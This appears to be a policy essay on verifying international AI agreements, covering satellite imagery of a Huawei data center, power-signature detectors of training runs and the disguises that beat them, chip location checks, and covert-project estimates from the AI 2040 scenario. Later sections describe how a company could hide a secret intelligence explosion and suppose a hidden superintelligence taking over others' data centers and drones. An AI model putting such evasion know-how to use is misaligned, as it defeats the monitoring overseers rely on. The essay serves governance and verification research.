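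Satellite images also gave clues about whether the buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when the blades are turning because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. By August 2026, three of the buildings showed signs of operating. A local government notice suggested that the fourth was complete but not yet running.

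Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the site, puts the power of the three running buildings at 170 MW, after allowing for a reported rack occupancy of about 76% in the area. Cottier and Bye assumed that chips go into use four months after Huawei sells them, and estimated from its sales that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about three quarters of the performance of an H100, and they put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

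The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the upper bound is almost four times the lower. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the central estimate was 89,000 until the day the analysis appeared. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz warned in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building, and the width of the interval supports their warning. The estimate is still precise enough for some strategic questions. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity. Even if Horinger were at the top of its interval, Colossus 2 would be about eight times as large.

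According to the log, workers began clearing land in October 2023. The first AI building was running by June 2025, 20 months later, and the third by August 2026, after 34 months. Another was under construction that month, and the researchers expect it to open in February 2028. Anyone worried about Horinger's growth has therefore had years to prepare, although the first building could have supported a smaller project much sooner.

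### How late the evidence arrives

The dates in the log show roughly how long it takes an outside analyst to learn of an event at a site. The table compares that delay for different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | When it appears | Delay before analysts have it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Start of construction | About 3 days between free low-resolution images, longer under cloud | Measured |
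| Finished roofs | About 5 months before first power | About 3 days, longer under cloud | Delay measured; 5 months assumed |
| Cooling units, generators, substations | Last months of construction | 2 to 9 months between log entries for Horinger's South zone | Measured at one site |
| Turning fans and water vapour | Once the building runs | Up to 68 days for one Horinger building and 98 for another | Measured at one site |
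| Permits | Before or during construction | Depends on the local authority; some never go online | Not measured |
| Chip sales | 3 to 4 months before the chips start work | Probably a few months, if the buyer is known | Estimated |
| Heat and electricity use | Once the building runs | Depends on access to thermal images or grid data | Not measured |
| Interpretation and publication | After the last image | 11 weeks for the Horinger analysis | Measured once |

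Low-resolution satellite images are free and frequent enough to reveal land clearing within days, if someone is looking at the right place. Counting cooling fans requires much sharper images, which are taken only sporadically. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. A customer can request a new one, but must wait for the satellite to pass over in clear weather. Private researchers often use old images instead. When Epoch AI updated *Alibaba Zhangbei* in July 2026, the latest image of that site was almost seven months old.

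A government with its own satellites and analysts would not need to ration images, and could probably cut the delay from months to days for a site it already watched closely. Faster processing would help less. *China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite* (Uko, 2026) describes a satellite that analyses its own images to cut processing from hours to minutes. Saving a few hours is useful for tracking ships or troops, but matters little when construction takes a year and analysts may need weeks to agree on a building's purpose.

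### Seeing the building but missing the switch

These signals describe the building and its equipment, but a red line such as intelligence recursion concerns what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Analysts studying the Horinger site could make that distinction because AI servers need so much cooling. But Huawei's documents describe the servers there as designed for both training and inference (running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions), and the images don't show how Huawei divides the chips between the two.

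Elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data center even larger than Horinger, with chips "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The evidence that it handles training comes from its operator's description. The AI company DeepSeek is building another large site in the region. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the project has been in the news since the summer and could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, so rivals have more than a year of warning. TechNode (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Huawei chips there for inference and currently has no plans to train on them. If DeepSeek switched to training after the site opened, the cooling fans would run as before, so satellite images of them would not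 reveal the change.

At American sites, too, Epoch AI's researchers often don't know who rents a data center or how much of it each tenant uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless it requires providers to identify their customers.

Satellite images would miss a dash that needs no new construction. If a company with a site like Horinger moved most of its chips to automated research and needed six months to reach a decisive capability, a government that relied on images alone would see no sign of the dash before it succeeded. Its warning time would be zero.

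This gap will probably grow. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. As companies finish larger data centers for ordinary business, they can start larger research projects without building anything first.

A company that switched a large share of its chips away from customers might have to raise prices, ration access or rent capacity elsewhere, and outsiders could notice. But AI companies do these things anyway when demand is high, and a company with spare capacity could avoid them. Such evidence might persuade an agency to look harder at a company, but it would hardly justify a missile strike.

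The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing power unilaterally. It also proposes that companies "pace" dangerous automated research by moving chips from research to serving customers or to safety work. A foreign government watching from outside would struggle to tell whether a company had moved chips to or from research.

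### Whether power or heat could reveal it

Electricity use is a more promising clue than a photograph, because it changes with the work the chips do. Spies might obtain grid data, or a government might place its own measuring devices on the grid. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes power monitoring as a useful complement to satellites, since a data center that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. But the method normally requires the utility's cooperation, and an operator can avoid the grid by generating its own power. Total consumption is also a poor guide to what the chips are doing, because a busy data center draws a great deal of power whether it is training a model or answering questions.

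The pattern of power use over time is more informative. In each step of a large training run, thousands of chips compute together at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks the cycle as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

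Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result. A meter like this could cut the detection lag for a switch to large-scale training to about a day.

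The meter has to take at least two readings a second at the site, so a rival would usually need the operator's consent, as with inspections or devices in the chips. A spy at the utility might see some of the same signal, since the power swings are large enough for grid operators to treat them as an engineering problem. Hourly consumption figures would be useless because they average out the swings. Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated data, and other machinery with a similar cycle could set off the detector.

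A more serious problem for MAIM is that a recursion might not look like training. In the simulations, one large run used 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and several smaller training runs ran in the background even when the site was mainly serving customers. AI agents that write code and read results are running inference, and the experiments they start may be small. Automated research might therefore look much like ordinary business on a power meter. In that case, the detector would miss the research and catch only the large training run that followed it.

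Heat is less informative than power. It roughly follows total electricity use, but walls, water and cooling equipment smooth out changes that last only a second, so a satellite could not detect the rapid, regular power swings of a training run. Thermal images might show whether a building is in use, since a working data center tends to stay within a narrow temperature range all day. The Federation of American Scientists leaves this to future research and points to HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 that can show details of about 3.5 metres.

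Sharper images do not necessarily give accurate temperatures. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave infrared. Satellites that measure the absolute temperature of the sea compare two channels at longer wavelengths to correct for water vapour in the air, and their images are much coarser. On land, HotSat-2 might show that a roof had become warmer but not how many megawatts the chips inside were using.

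A site that serves customers in one region is probably busier by day than by night, while research can run around the clock. If the difference between day and night disappeared, the operator might have switched the chips to research. But customers in other time zones, or routine jobs that the operator saves for the night, could have the same effect. To tell these explanations apart, a government would need thermal images from different hours over many weeks, and a record of the site's normal pattern from before the switch.

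## Monitoring devices in chips and data centers

A meter inside a data center would show much sooner than roof temperatures whether a rival had switched its chips to research, but the rival would have to let someone install it. Cooperative monitoring, which the monitored state agrees to, can use devices attached to the chips, records of the work they do, and inspectors who live near the site. Most researchers who study these methods intend them for treaties, not to support threats of sabotage. But Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to develop into verification, and a shorter detection lag would help a government that relied on deterrence just as much.

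### What monitors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker of RAND and several colleagues, divides verification by the ways a state could cheat. A state could misdescribe a forbidden project, so monitors have to confirm that a declared model came from the data, code and computing power its developer reports. An accurately described project might still break the rules, so monitors also have to test the declared work, for example by repeating an evaluation of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

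A state might instead leave the project out of its declarations. If the project ran in a data center the monitors knew about, they could detect it by accounting for all the computing done there, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. If it ran in an undeclared data center, the monitors would first have to find the building.

If a company secretly moved half its chips from serving customers to automated research, it would have to misdescribe or omit the research, and either would leave a discrepancy that monitors could find.

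Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of monitoring. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the network links between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. The framework covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so a project that took only a few weeks could finish before it reached that scale.

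### Where the chips are

Location checks are the closest to everyday use, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. In the leading method, a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which returns a reply with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time *t*,

distance from the server ≤ speed of light × *t* ÷ 2.

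A reply that takes two milliseconds shows the chip is within 300 km. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Satellite navigation works less well because people can fake the signals and data center walls often block them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

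In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check. It found that only these "pings" and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

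Pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET figures in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not whether a company has moved it to the building next door. A ping also doesn't show what the chip is doing. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends using pings to generate leads and sending inspectors to investigate them. A ping takes a fraction of a second, but an inspection requires travel and the host country's permission, so resolving a suspicious reading could take weeks.

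Nvidia already has a product of this kind, its free Fleet Intelligence software, which uses data from the servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. The software covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), roughly the number that Cottier and Bye estimate for Huawei's Horinger site alone. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer firms that rent out AI chips, to use the software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It has not given a start date. Nvidia also plans to send inspectors for on-site checks (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

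American law may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department set rules for tracking exported AI chips or monitoring inventories of them. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the act to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not passed that bill by the next day, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, has called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

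The Act leaves the choice of method open. Companies might have to make their chips send a location signal when they come online, or might only have to attest to where the chips are or allow "periodic" audits. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Periodic audits can also be slow. If auditors came once a year, a diversion that began at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average. The bill does not require anything that would disable a diverted chip, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

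Even with the best method, the Act would help only one side of a standoff between the United States and China. Washington would learn where exported American chips were but nothing about Huawei's chips, and Beijing would learn nothing about the chips in American data centers. China is also suspicious of American tracking. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's H20 chips contained location tracking and a remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Both countries would probably insist on examining any monitoring device before agreeing to host it.

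### What the chips are doing

Chips could record their own work. Many already have security features that check which software they start with and protect data during processing. Developers could extend these features so that a chip kept a log of its activity, which monitors would analyse without seeing the company's secrets. These logs could eventually give the most complete view of a chip's work, and monitors could receive them almost continuously. But a government would have to trust a log from a chip designed by its rival or its rival's supplier. Baker and colleagues think states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

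A network tap avoids some of that problem because it is a separate device that both sides can examine. It copies the data passing between chips so that monitors can compare the traffic with what the operator has declared. Technicians could fit some versions to existing data centers. Nobody has yet solved the harder problem of proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

Sensors are simpler, since they measure only physical quantities such as power. But even a meter that can detect large training runs, like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated, might not distinguish automated research from serving customers. Monitors could tell them apart by checking records afterwards. The developer would keep its data, its code and saved versions of its models, and monitors would rerun a sample of the work on secure chips that both sides trusted.

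Checking records after the fact can be quick. Suppose the developer has falsified 5% of its records, and monitors rerun 20 records chosen at random each day. They have a 64% chance of picking a false one on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. These odds assume that a rerun always exposes a false record. In practice, a developer might write code to fool the check, and honest reruns can differ slightly because large models do not always give the same result twice. Engineers would then argue over what caused a mismatch, and a guilty government could drag out the argument for weeks.

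Monitors must also look for work that is missing from the records. They would add up the declared computing and compare it with the amount the site could have done, as estimated from sensor readings. If that estimate can be wrong by 10%, the operator of a site with 100,000 chips could hide work equal to the full-time use of 10,000 chips. With an error of 2%, the operator could still hide the work of 2,000. Better models for estimating computing from power use would therefore limit the size of a hidden project, and Baker and colleagues list developing them among the unsolved research problems.

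### Inspectors and staff

Inspectors living at the site could notice within hours that someone had covered a sensor, added a cable or locked them out of a room. They would learn less from watching the servers, which look the same whatever code they run. They would mainly protect the monitoring devices and inspect suspicious racks without having to wait for a visa.

The company's employees know what the work is for, which sensors can't measure. A whistleblower who reported that the company had handed its research over to AI agents could shorten both the detection lag and the assessment lag. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need no new technology. But they may fail if the project needs only a few loyal people, which automation makes more likely.

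Rival states have not yet run any of these systems on each other's AI chips, so the delays in the table are rough estimates based on how each method works.

| Method | What it measures | Delay before a report | Time to resolve a suspicious report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location ping | Greatest possible distance from a known server | Seconds to a day | Days to weeks, including a visit | Demonstrated; Nvidia's related tool is in use |
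| Usage report from the chip | Software and models the chip runs | Minutes to a day | Days to weeks | Basic security features in use; treaty version proposed |
| Network tap | Data passing between chips | Minutes to a day | Days to weeks | Proposed |
| Power sensor | Pattern and amount of power use | Minutes to a day | Days, if monitors can check records | Tested in simulations |
| Rerunning of records | Whether declared work took place as described | Days | Days to weeks | Proposed; research under way |
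| Resident inspectors | Physical changes and tampering | Hours | Hours to days | Familiar from arms control; proposed for AI |

If these estimates are about right, monitoring could cut the detection lag from months to days. Much of the remaining delay would be assessment lag, spent finding out whether a strange reading had an innocent cause. A government should therefore judge a monitoring system partly by how quickly inspectors can enter a site after an alarm.

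### The years before the first report

States would have to agree on the devices, build them and install them before receiving any reports. They would do this work only once, so it would not add to the delay in each later crisis. But the devices would not help rivals detect a dash that began before the system was ready.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates which agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

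| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

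They made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms might improve quickly. Even so, they think states that tried hard could verify rules for data centers "within a few years". One of their schemes would put simple monitoring hardware in data centers and send the results for confidential analysis to a separate facility that both sides had checked.

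A government worried about a dash has to notice a sudden danger and respond in time, so it needs something close to the emergency agreement. That agreement is rated only a "maybe" after five years. Rules for data centers look more promising, and with a clear limit on automated research, monitors could treat the emergency as an ordinary violation that they already knew how to recognise.

The chip bill shows how long even a simple system can take. It would require only a way to tell where chips are, and it needs no agreement with China. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026 and the department used the full year, the requirement would come about two and a half years after the bill was introduced.

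States could shorten the wait by building and testing devices before they have a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest running pilot programmes and paying experts to attack the designs. Without that work, the hardware layers will probably remain open to cheating, and governments that suddenly wanted an agreement would have to rely mostly on inspectors, interviews and spies.

### Would a cheat have to win within hours?

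In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), Aarne and Petrie (2025) are optimistic about what fast monitoring could achieve. A flexHEG is an extra processor sealed in a tamper-resistant case with an AI chip. It can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and block certain kinds of work.

States could use these devices only for verification. Any state could still break the rules at any time, but its rivals would find out almost at once and could abandon the rules too. A state that cheated would then have to do something decisive before its rivals reacted, "perhaps in a matter of hours", which Aarne and Petrie thought implausible in April 2025.

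Alternatively, the devices could enforce the rules by blocking forbidden work, and changing those rules would require signatures from all or most members. This would make cheating harder, but if a state secretly found a way around its own devices, its rivals' chips would still be locked. If the rivals noticed within a day but needed three months to unlock their chips, the cheat would have a three-month lead, which it might extend by refusing to sign an update to unlock them. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable.

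They support the argument with a simple model of two rival states. Give the agreement a value of 1 to each state, and let *G* be the value of winning an AI race. Let *x* be the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the state that cheats first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and catastrophe are both worth zero. Neither state gains by cheating as long as

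*G*(1 − *x*)*w* < 1.

If *G* is 1.5 and *x* is 10%, the agreement holds as long as *w* is below 74%. Fast detection keeps *w* near 50% because the rival loses little time before joining the race.

But the same formula shows that faster detection won't always deter cheating. Even with instant detection and *w* at 50%, cheating is worthwhile at a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever *G* is above about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie say that *G* could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. Faster monitors would not restrain such a state unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was much higher. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat, a preference that makes gambling on a race more attractive.

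The claim about hours depends on an immediate reaction as well as immediate detection. In the earlier example, assessment, decision and action took six months in total. If monitors detected the cheating on its first day but the other steps took as long as before, the cheat would still have six months to win. Direct evidence and a plan agreed in advance could speed up the response. If they cut assessment to two weeks and the decision to one month, and action still took a month, the cheat would have two and a half months. That would be much better against a six-month dash, but still too slow against the recursion of days to weeks that Abecassis thinks possible.

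Rivals could react faster by resuming their own AI work than by attacking the cheat's data centers. Under an agreement based on verification, they would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could start an extremely rapid and dangerous race. Even a two-week head start could matter if the cheat's research had already sped up.

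A careful cheat would also avoid any single obvious violation. It could prepare the code in advance, run small experiments below the limit, and report a series of broken sensors. Aarne and Petrie model only two choices, complying or cheating, but acknowledge that real behaviour would include many suspicious acts in between, such as refusing an inspection. If a rival withdrew over one broken sensor, it would wreck the agreement without good reason, but waiting for proof would give the cheat more time.

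The case for letting the devices enforce the rules gets stronger as AI progress speeds up. If a dash would take a year, devices that only report leave time to respond, and they avoid the danger of one side unlocking its chips while the other's stay locked. If a dash would take a week, no government is likely to complete the other three steps in time, so chips that block the work might be better, even at some risk of a secret flaw. Aarne and Petrie likewise think enforcement would be more stable if a short violation could bring a decisive advantage. But enforcement is technically harder, because the rules must be precise enough for a device to distinguish dangerous research from ordinary computing.

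All these calculations assume the cheating party uses chips with working monitors. A covert project on undeclared chips would send no reports, so its detection lag would still depend on spies, satellites and purchase records.

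## Estimates of how much a covert project could hide and how fast it could move

The danger of a covert project depends on how many chips a state could hide and how quickly it could work with them. Estimates of both accompany *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal called Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the deal but does not predict it. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if one tries hard to cheat.

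### How many chips could escape the count

Under Plan A, both governments would control the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow each new chip to a licensed data center. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains how inspectors would find existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Each country would then audit the other's licensed sites, using monitoring technology that would take a year or two to get ready.

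A cheating state would have to divert its chips before the count. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval). This assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. Astral Codex Ten uses 1.5%, just above the top of that range.

In this estimate, a diversion succeeds if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of it, even if American analysts notice missing shipments or hear rumours of a secret site. The assessment lag therefore ends when unambiguous evidence arrives, but the detection lag could end much earlier. A government willing to act on weaker evidence would catch smaller diversions but would also have more false alarms.

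In the branch of the scenario that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the project's share is

500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.25%.

Applying the full interval to the same total gives a range of 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's own model gave a median of 1.5 million around the time of publication, before allowing for the chance that the United States would discover the project. These figures do not match exactly, partly because the deal starts in 2030, when the world would have more chips than in early 2029. Members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they still consider the estimates very uncertain.

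Even 500,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to house. They would need about a gigawatt at the ratio of power to computing estimated for Huawei's Horinger site, though newer chips would need less. The scenario puts the project under a hydroelectric dam, which could supply the electricity on site.

### Evidence from smuggling

Smugglers have already moved chips on this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power has not been publicly documented.

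The 660,000 H100-equivalents were probably a larger share of the world's total than the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to get. The group's 2025 *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027 put the world's stock at about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and projected that it would grow 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 18 million by the end of 2025, and 660,000 would be 3.7% of that.

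Smugglers had an easier task, though, because they had several years and their customers could install the chips in ordinary Chinese data centers without worrying about American inspectors. Still, their success shows how much the low estimate depends on competent enforcement.

Inspectors would also need a much better starting count than outsiders have today. ChinaTalk reports that two independent studies put China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it treats the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. A 20% error would be 560,000 H100-equivalents, more than the scenario's entire covert project would use.

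### Why a hidden project would take a decade

In the scenario, the covert project builds AI that surpasses top human experts around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044. One commenter on the announcement found this baffling. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before an open race would have produced superintelligence, so the project seemed to need 14 years to do one year's work. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the covert project has.

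A simple formula shows what that disadvantage might mean. Let *T* be the time the remaining research would take with computing power *C*. A project with only *c* would need

*T* × (*C* ÷ *c*)^*a*,

where *a* measures how strongly research speed depends on computing power. If *a* were 1, a project with a 200th of the computing power would take 200 years to do a year's work. If *a* were 0.5, it would take about 14 years. This formula is much cruder than the group's model, but a value near 0.5 reproduces the scenario's dates.

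The table applies the formula to one year of remaining work and 100 million H100-equivalents of open research.

| Hidden computing power (H100-equivalents) | Years needed if *a* = 0.5 | Years needed if *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 22 | 6.5 |
| 500,000 | 14 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 million | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| 2.8 million | 6.0 | 2.9 |

At 500,000, a modest change in *a* cuts the time from 14 years to five. The formula also treats the world's research as a single effort, but rival companies repeat much of each other's work, so a hidden project's real disadvantage would be smaller than 200 to 1.

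Even five years is long compared with the lags discussed so far. If analysts took three years to find the project and governments took another year to stop it, the project would still be a year from finishing.

### What could shorten the decade

Better algorithms are the main danger, because a hidden project can copy them. If new methods let developers do the same research with a tenth of the chips, a project that had those methods from the start would need about four and a half years instead of 14, assuming *a* is 0.5. If the methods cut the chips required to a hundredth, the project would need less than a year and a half.

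Plan A would make this kind of copying easier because it requires companies to publish their research. This is meant to stop them from hiding dangerous breakthroughs, but the AI Futures Project accepts that new methods would also reach any covert project immediately. The plan therefore slows research on algorithms and lets AI improve mainly through more computing power, which a covert project cannot copy. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed for particular chips.

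Readers disagreed about how well this would work. One estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which would leave a small project with few breakthroughs it could use. Another doubted that regulators could slow research by more than a factor of two. A third pointed out that 1.5 million H100s could run a very large number of human-level minds if one chip does about as much computing as a human brain and somebody learns how to program them. Nobody knows how close researchers are to an algorithm that efficient, and finding one would invalidate the estimate of a decade.

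Better chips would help a hidden project less, since inspectors would track new chips from the factory and the project would have to rely on those it had diverted. One participant in the discussion believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a 14-year project would run out of working chips long before it finished. It could store some chips for later, but it would then have fewer running at once.

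Over a longer period, cheap hardware could make counting chips ineffective. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI that now takes a city-sized data center to train may one day need only the equipment of a university laboratory. Anyone could then hide enough chips, and inspectors would have to trace small purchases all over the world. This is one reason Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two.

A deal that started late would be more immediately dangerous. The scenario's deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. The group considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins once an intelligence explosion is well under way, because less work remains and a cheat could start with copies of far more capable models. If the open race were one month from superintelligence instead of a year, the formula would give the hidden project 14 months instead of 14 years. Subtracting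 the ten months of made-up lags used earlier would leave a response margin of only four months. Those lags also allow just four months to find the site, and analysts would probably need much longer to find one under a dam.

### The trade-off between secrecy and speed

A covert project that uses more chips can finish sooner but is easier to detect. With *a* at 0.5, doubling the chips from 500,000 to a million would cut the time from 14 years to ten, but the project would need twice as much electricity and would have to divert twice as many chips without leaving evidence.

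Staying small also carries a risk, because the project must stay secret for longer. One reader, discussing a stricter plan that would destroy chip factories, thought it more than 70% likely that spies would uncover a covert project. If the chance were 70% over 14 years, it would be about 8% a year, and a six-month project would have only a 4% chance of being discovered. The AI Futures Project also thinks the United States would very likely find a project of the scenario's size, even without the lie detectors and improved monitoring that it expects AI to make possible by 2040.

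A small project might not gain a decisive advantage even if it succeeded. Under Plan A, the rest of the world keeps improving its AI, so Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, thinks a hidden project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage. If governments had dismantled the chip industry instead, the same project might slowly improve its algorithms until it was only a few years from fully automating AI research. It would then probably reach superintelligence within a few more years, with no strong rival.

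The reader who favoured dismantling the industry drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a secret superintelligence in a world with few computers and robots would have to build its own army and factories, which rivals could see and bomb. Under Plan A, it could try to take over the data centers, robots and drones that everyone else had built. This objection is serious if superintelligence can outwit the defenses of a much larger economy. Otherwise, the other side's lead in computing power should be enough to contain the superintelligence.

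### A secret recursion in a known data center

So far we have assumed that the cheat must hide its chips, but a company that already has a large data center only needs to hide what the chips are doing. Colossus 2, for example, is in plain view and has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times Horinger's capacity and more than twice that of the covert project in the scenario.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses why and how a company might conceal such a project. The company might fear that its government would shut it down or take it over, or that rivals would speed up if they knew. Its government might also demand secrecy to protect a military advantage. The essay describes a secret intelligence explosion as somewhat unlikely but plausible.

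Secrecy is usually hard to maintain because people talk. A company that automated its research could rely on a few senior scientists directing thousands of AI workers. These workers could not discuss the project with family, and the company could record everything they wrote and erase their memories. It could also move its junior researchers to other teams to avoid a conspicuous wave of departures, and tell each remaining team about only part of the project.

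The company would still have to pay for the project. The essay's central range for the cost of an intelligence explosion is $10 billion to $100 billion, and investors usually want to see growing sales before they provide that much. But the company could keep selling older or smaller models to the public while using its best ones for research.

Those sales would also disguise what the chips were doing. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and uses 600,000 to serve customers. If it switches them to a smaller model that gives equally good answers with half the computing, it frees 300,000 H100-equivalents for secret research. Customers would notice no difference, and the building would look the same from above. An outsider could in principle compare the company's computing power with what its customers need, but only with good figures for how many requests it handles and how much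 computing each one takes.

A whistleblower is the most likely source of warning. But AI companies and their staff make so many dramatic claims that the public might dismiss an employee who announced that an intelligence explosion had begun. A commenter on the essay suggested that whistleblowers bring proof, such as logs of an AI system doing research on its own or a large collection of internal messages. This made the essay's writer somewhat more hopeful about whistleblowers. The same commenter warned that a company could spread false leaks in advance so that nobody would believe a real one.

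The essay understates some of the obstacles. Foreign spies already have strong reasons to target the leading laboratories, and a company might need customer feedback to train its best models. If competition stayed close, a company that withheld its best models could lose the revenue that pays for its chips. But these obstacles matter less the faster a recursion runs, since a company might be able to bear six months of lost sales.

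Plan A would reduce this danger, but not remove it, by monitoring the work in licensed data centers as well as counting chips. A participant in the discussion noted that, according to a footnote in the plan itself, a cheat could hide forbidden research inside permitted work. The plan doesn't estimate how much research could be hidden this way. Tom Davidson, another critic, objects that Plan A builds up "dry tinder", a vast stock of computing power that a government could quickly turn to dangerous research if the deal collapsed.

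The plan would address open cheating by putting important data centers where the other side can destroy them, such as some American ones in Mongolia. This would shorten the action lag, but China would still have to be sure enough of American cheating to order an attack.

### Who decides what the evidence means

The AI Futures Project's plan is much more detailed about collecting evidence than about judging it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal, because it makes computing power visible to governments without giving them procedures for deciding what to do. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, rejects the claim that the deal would work without trust, because each side would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring devices and inspectors, and whoever settled disputes. The two sides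 would also have to agree on how much evidence proves a violation.

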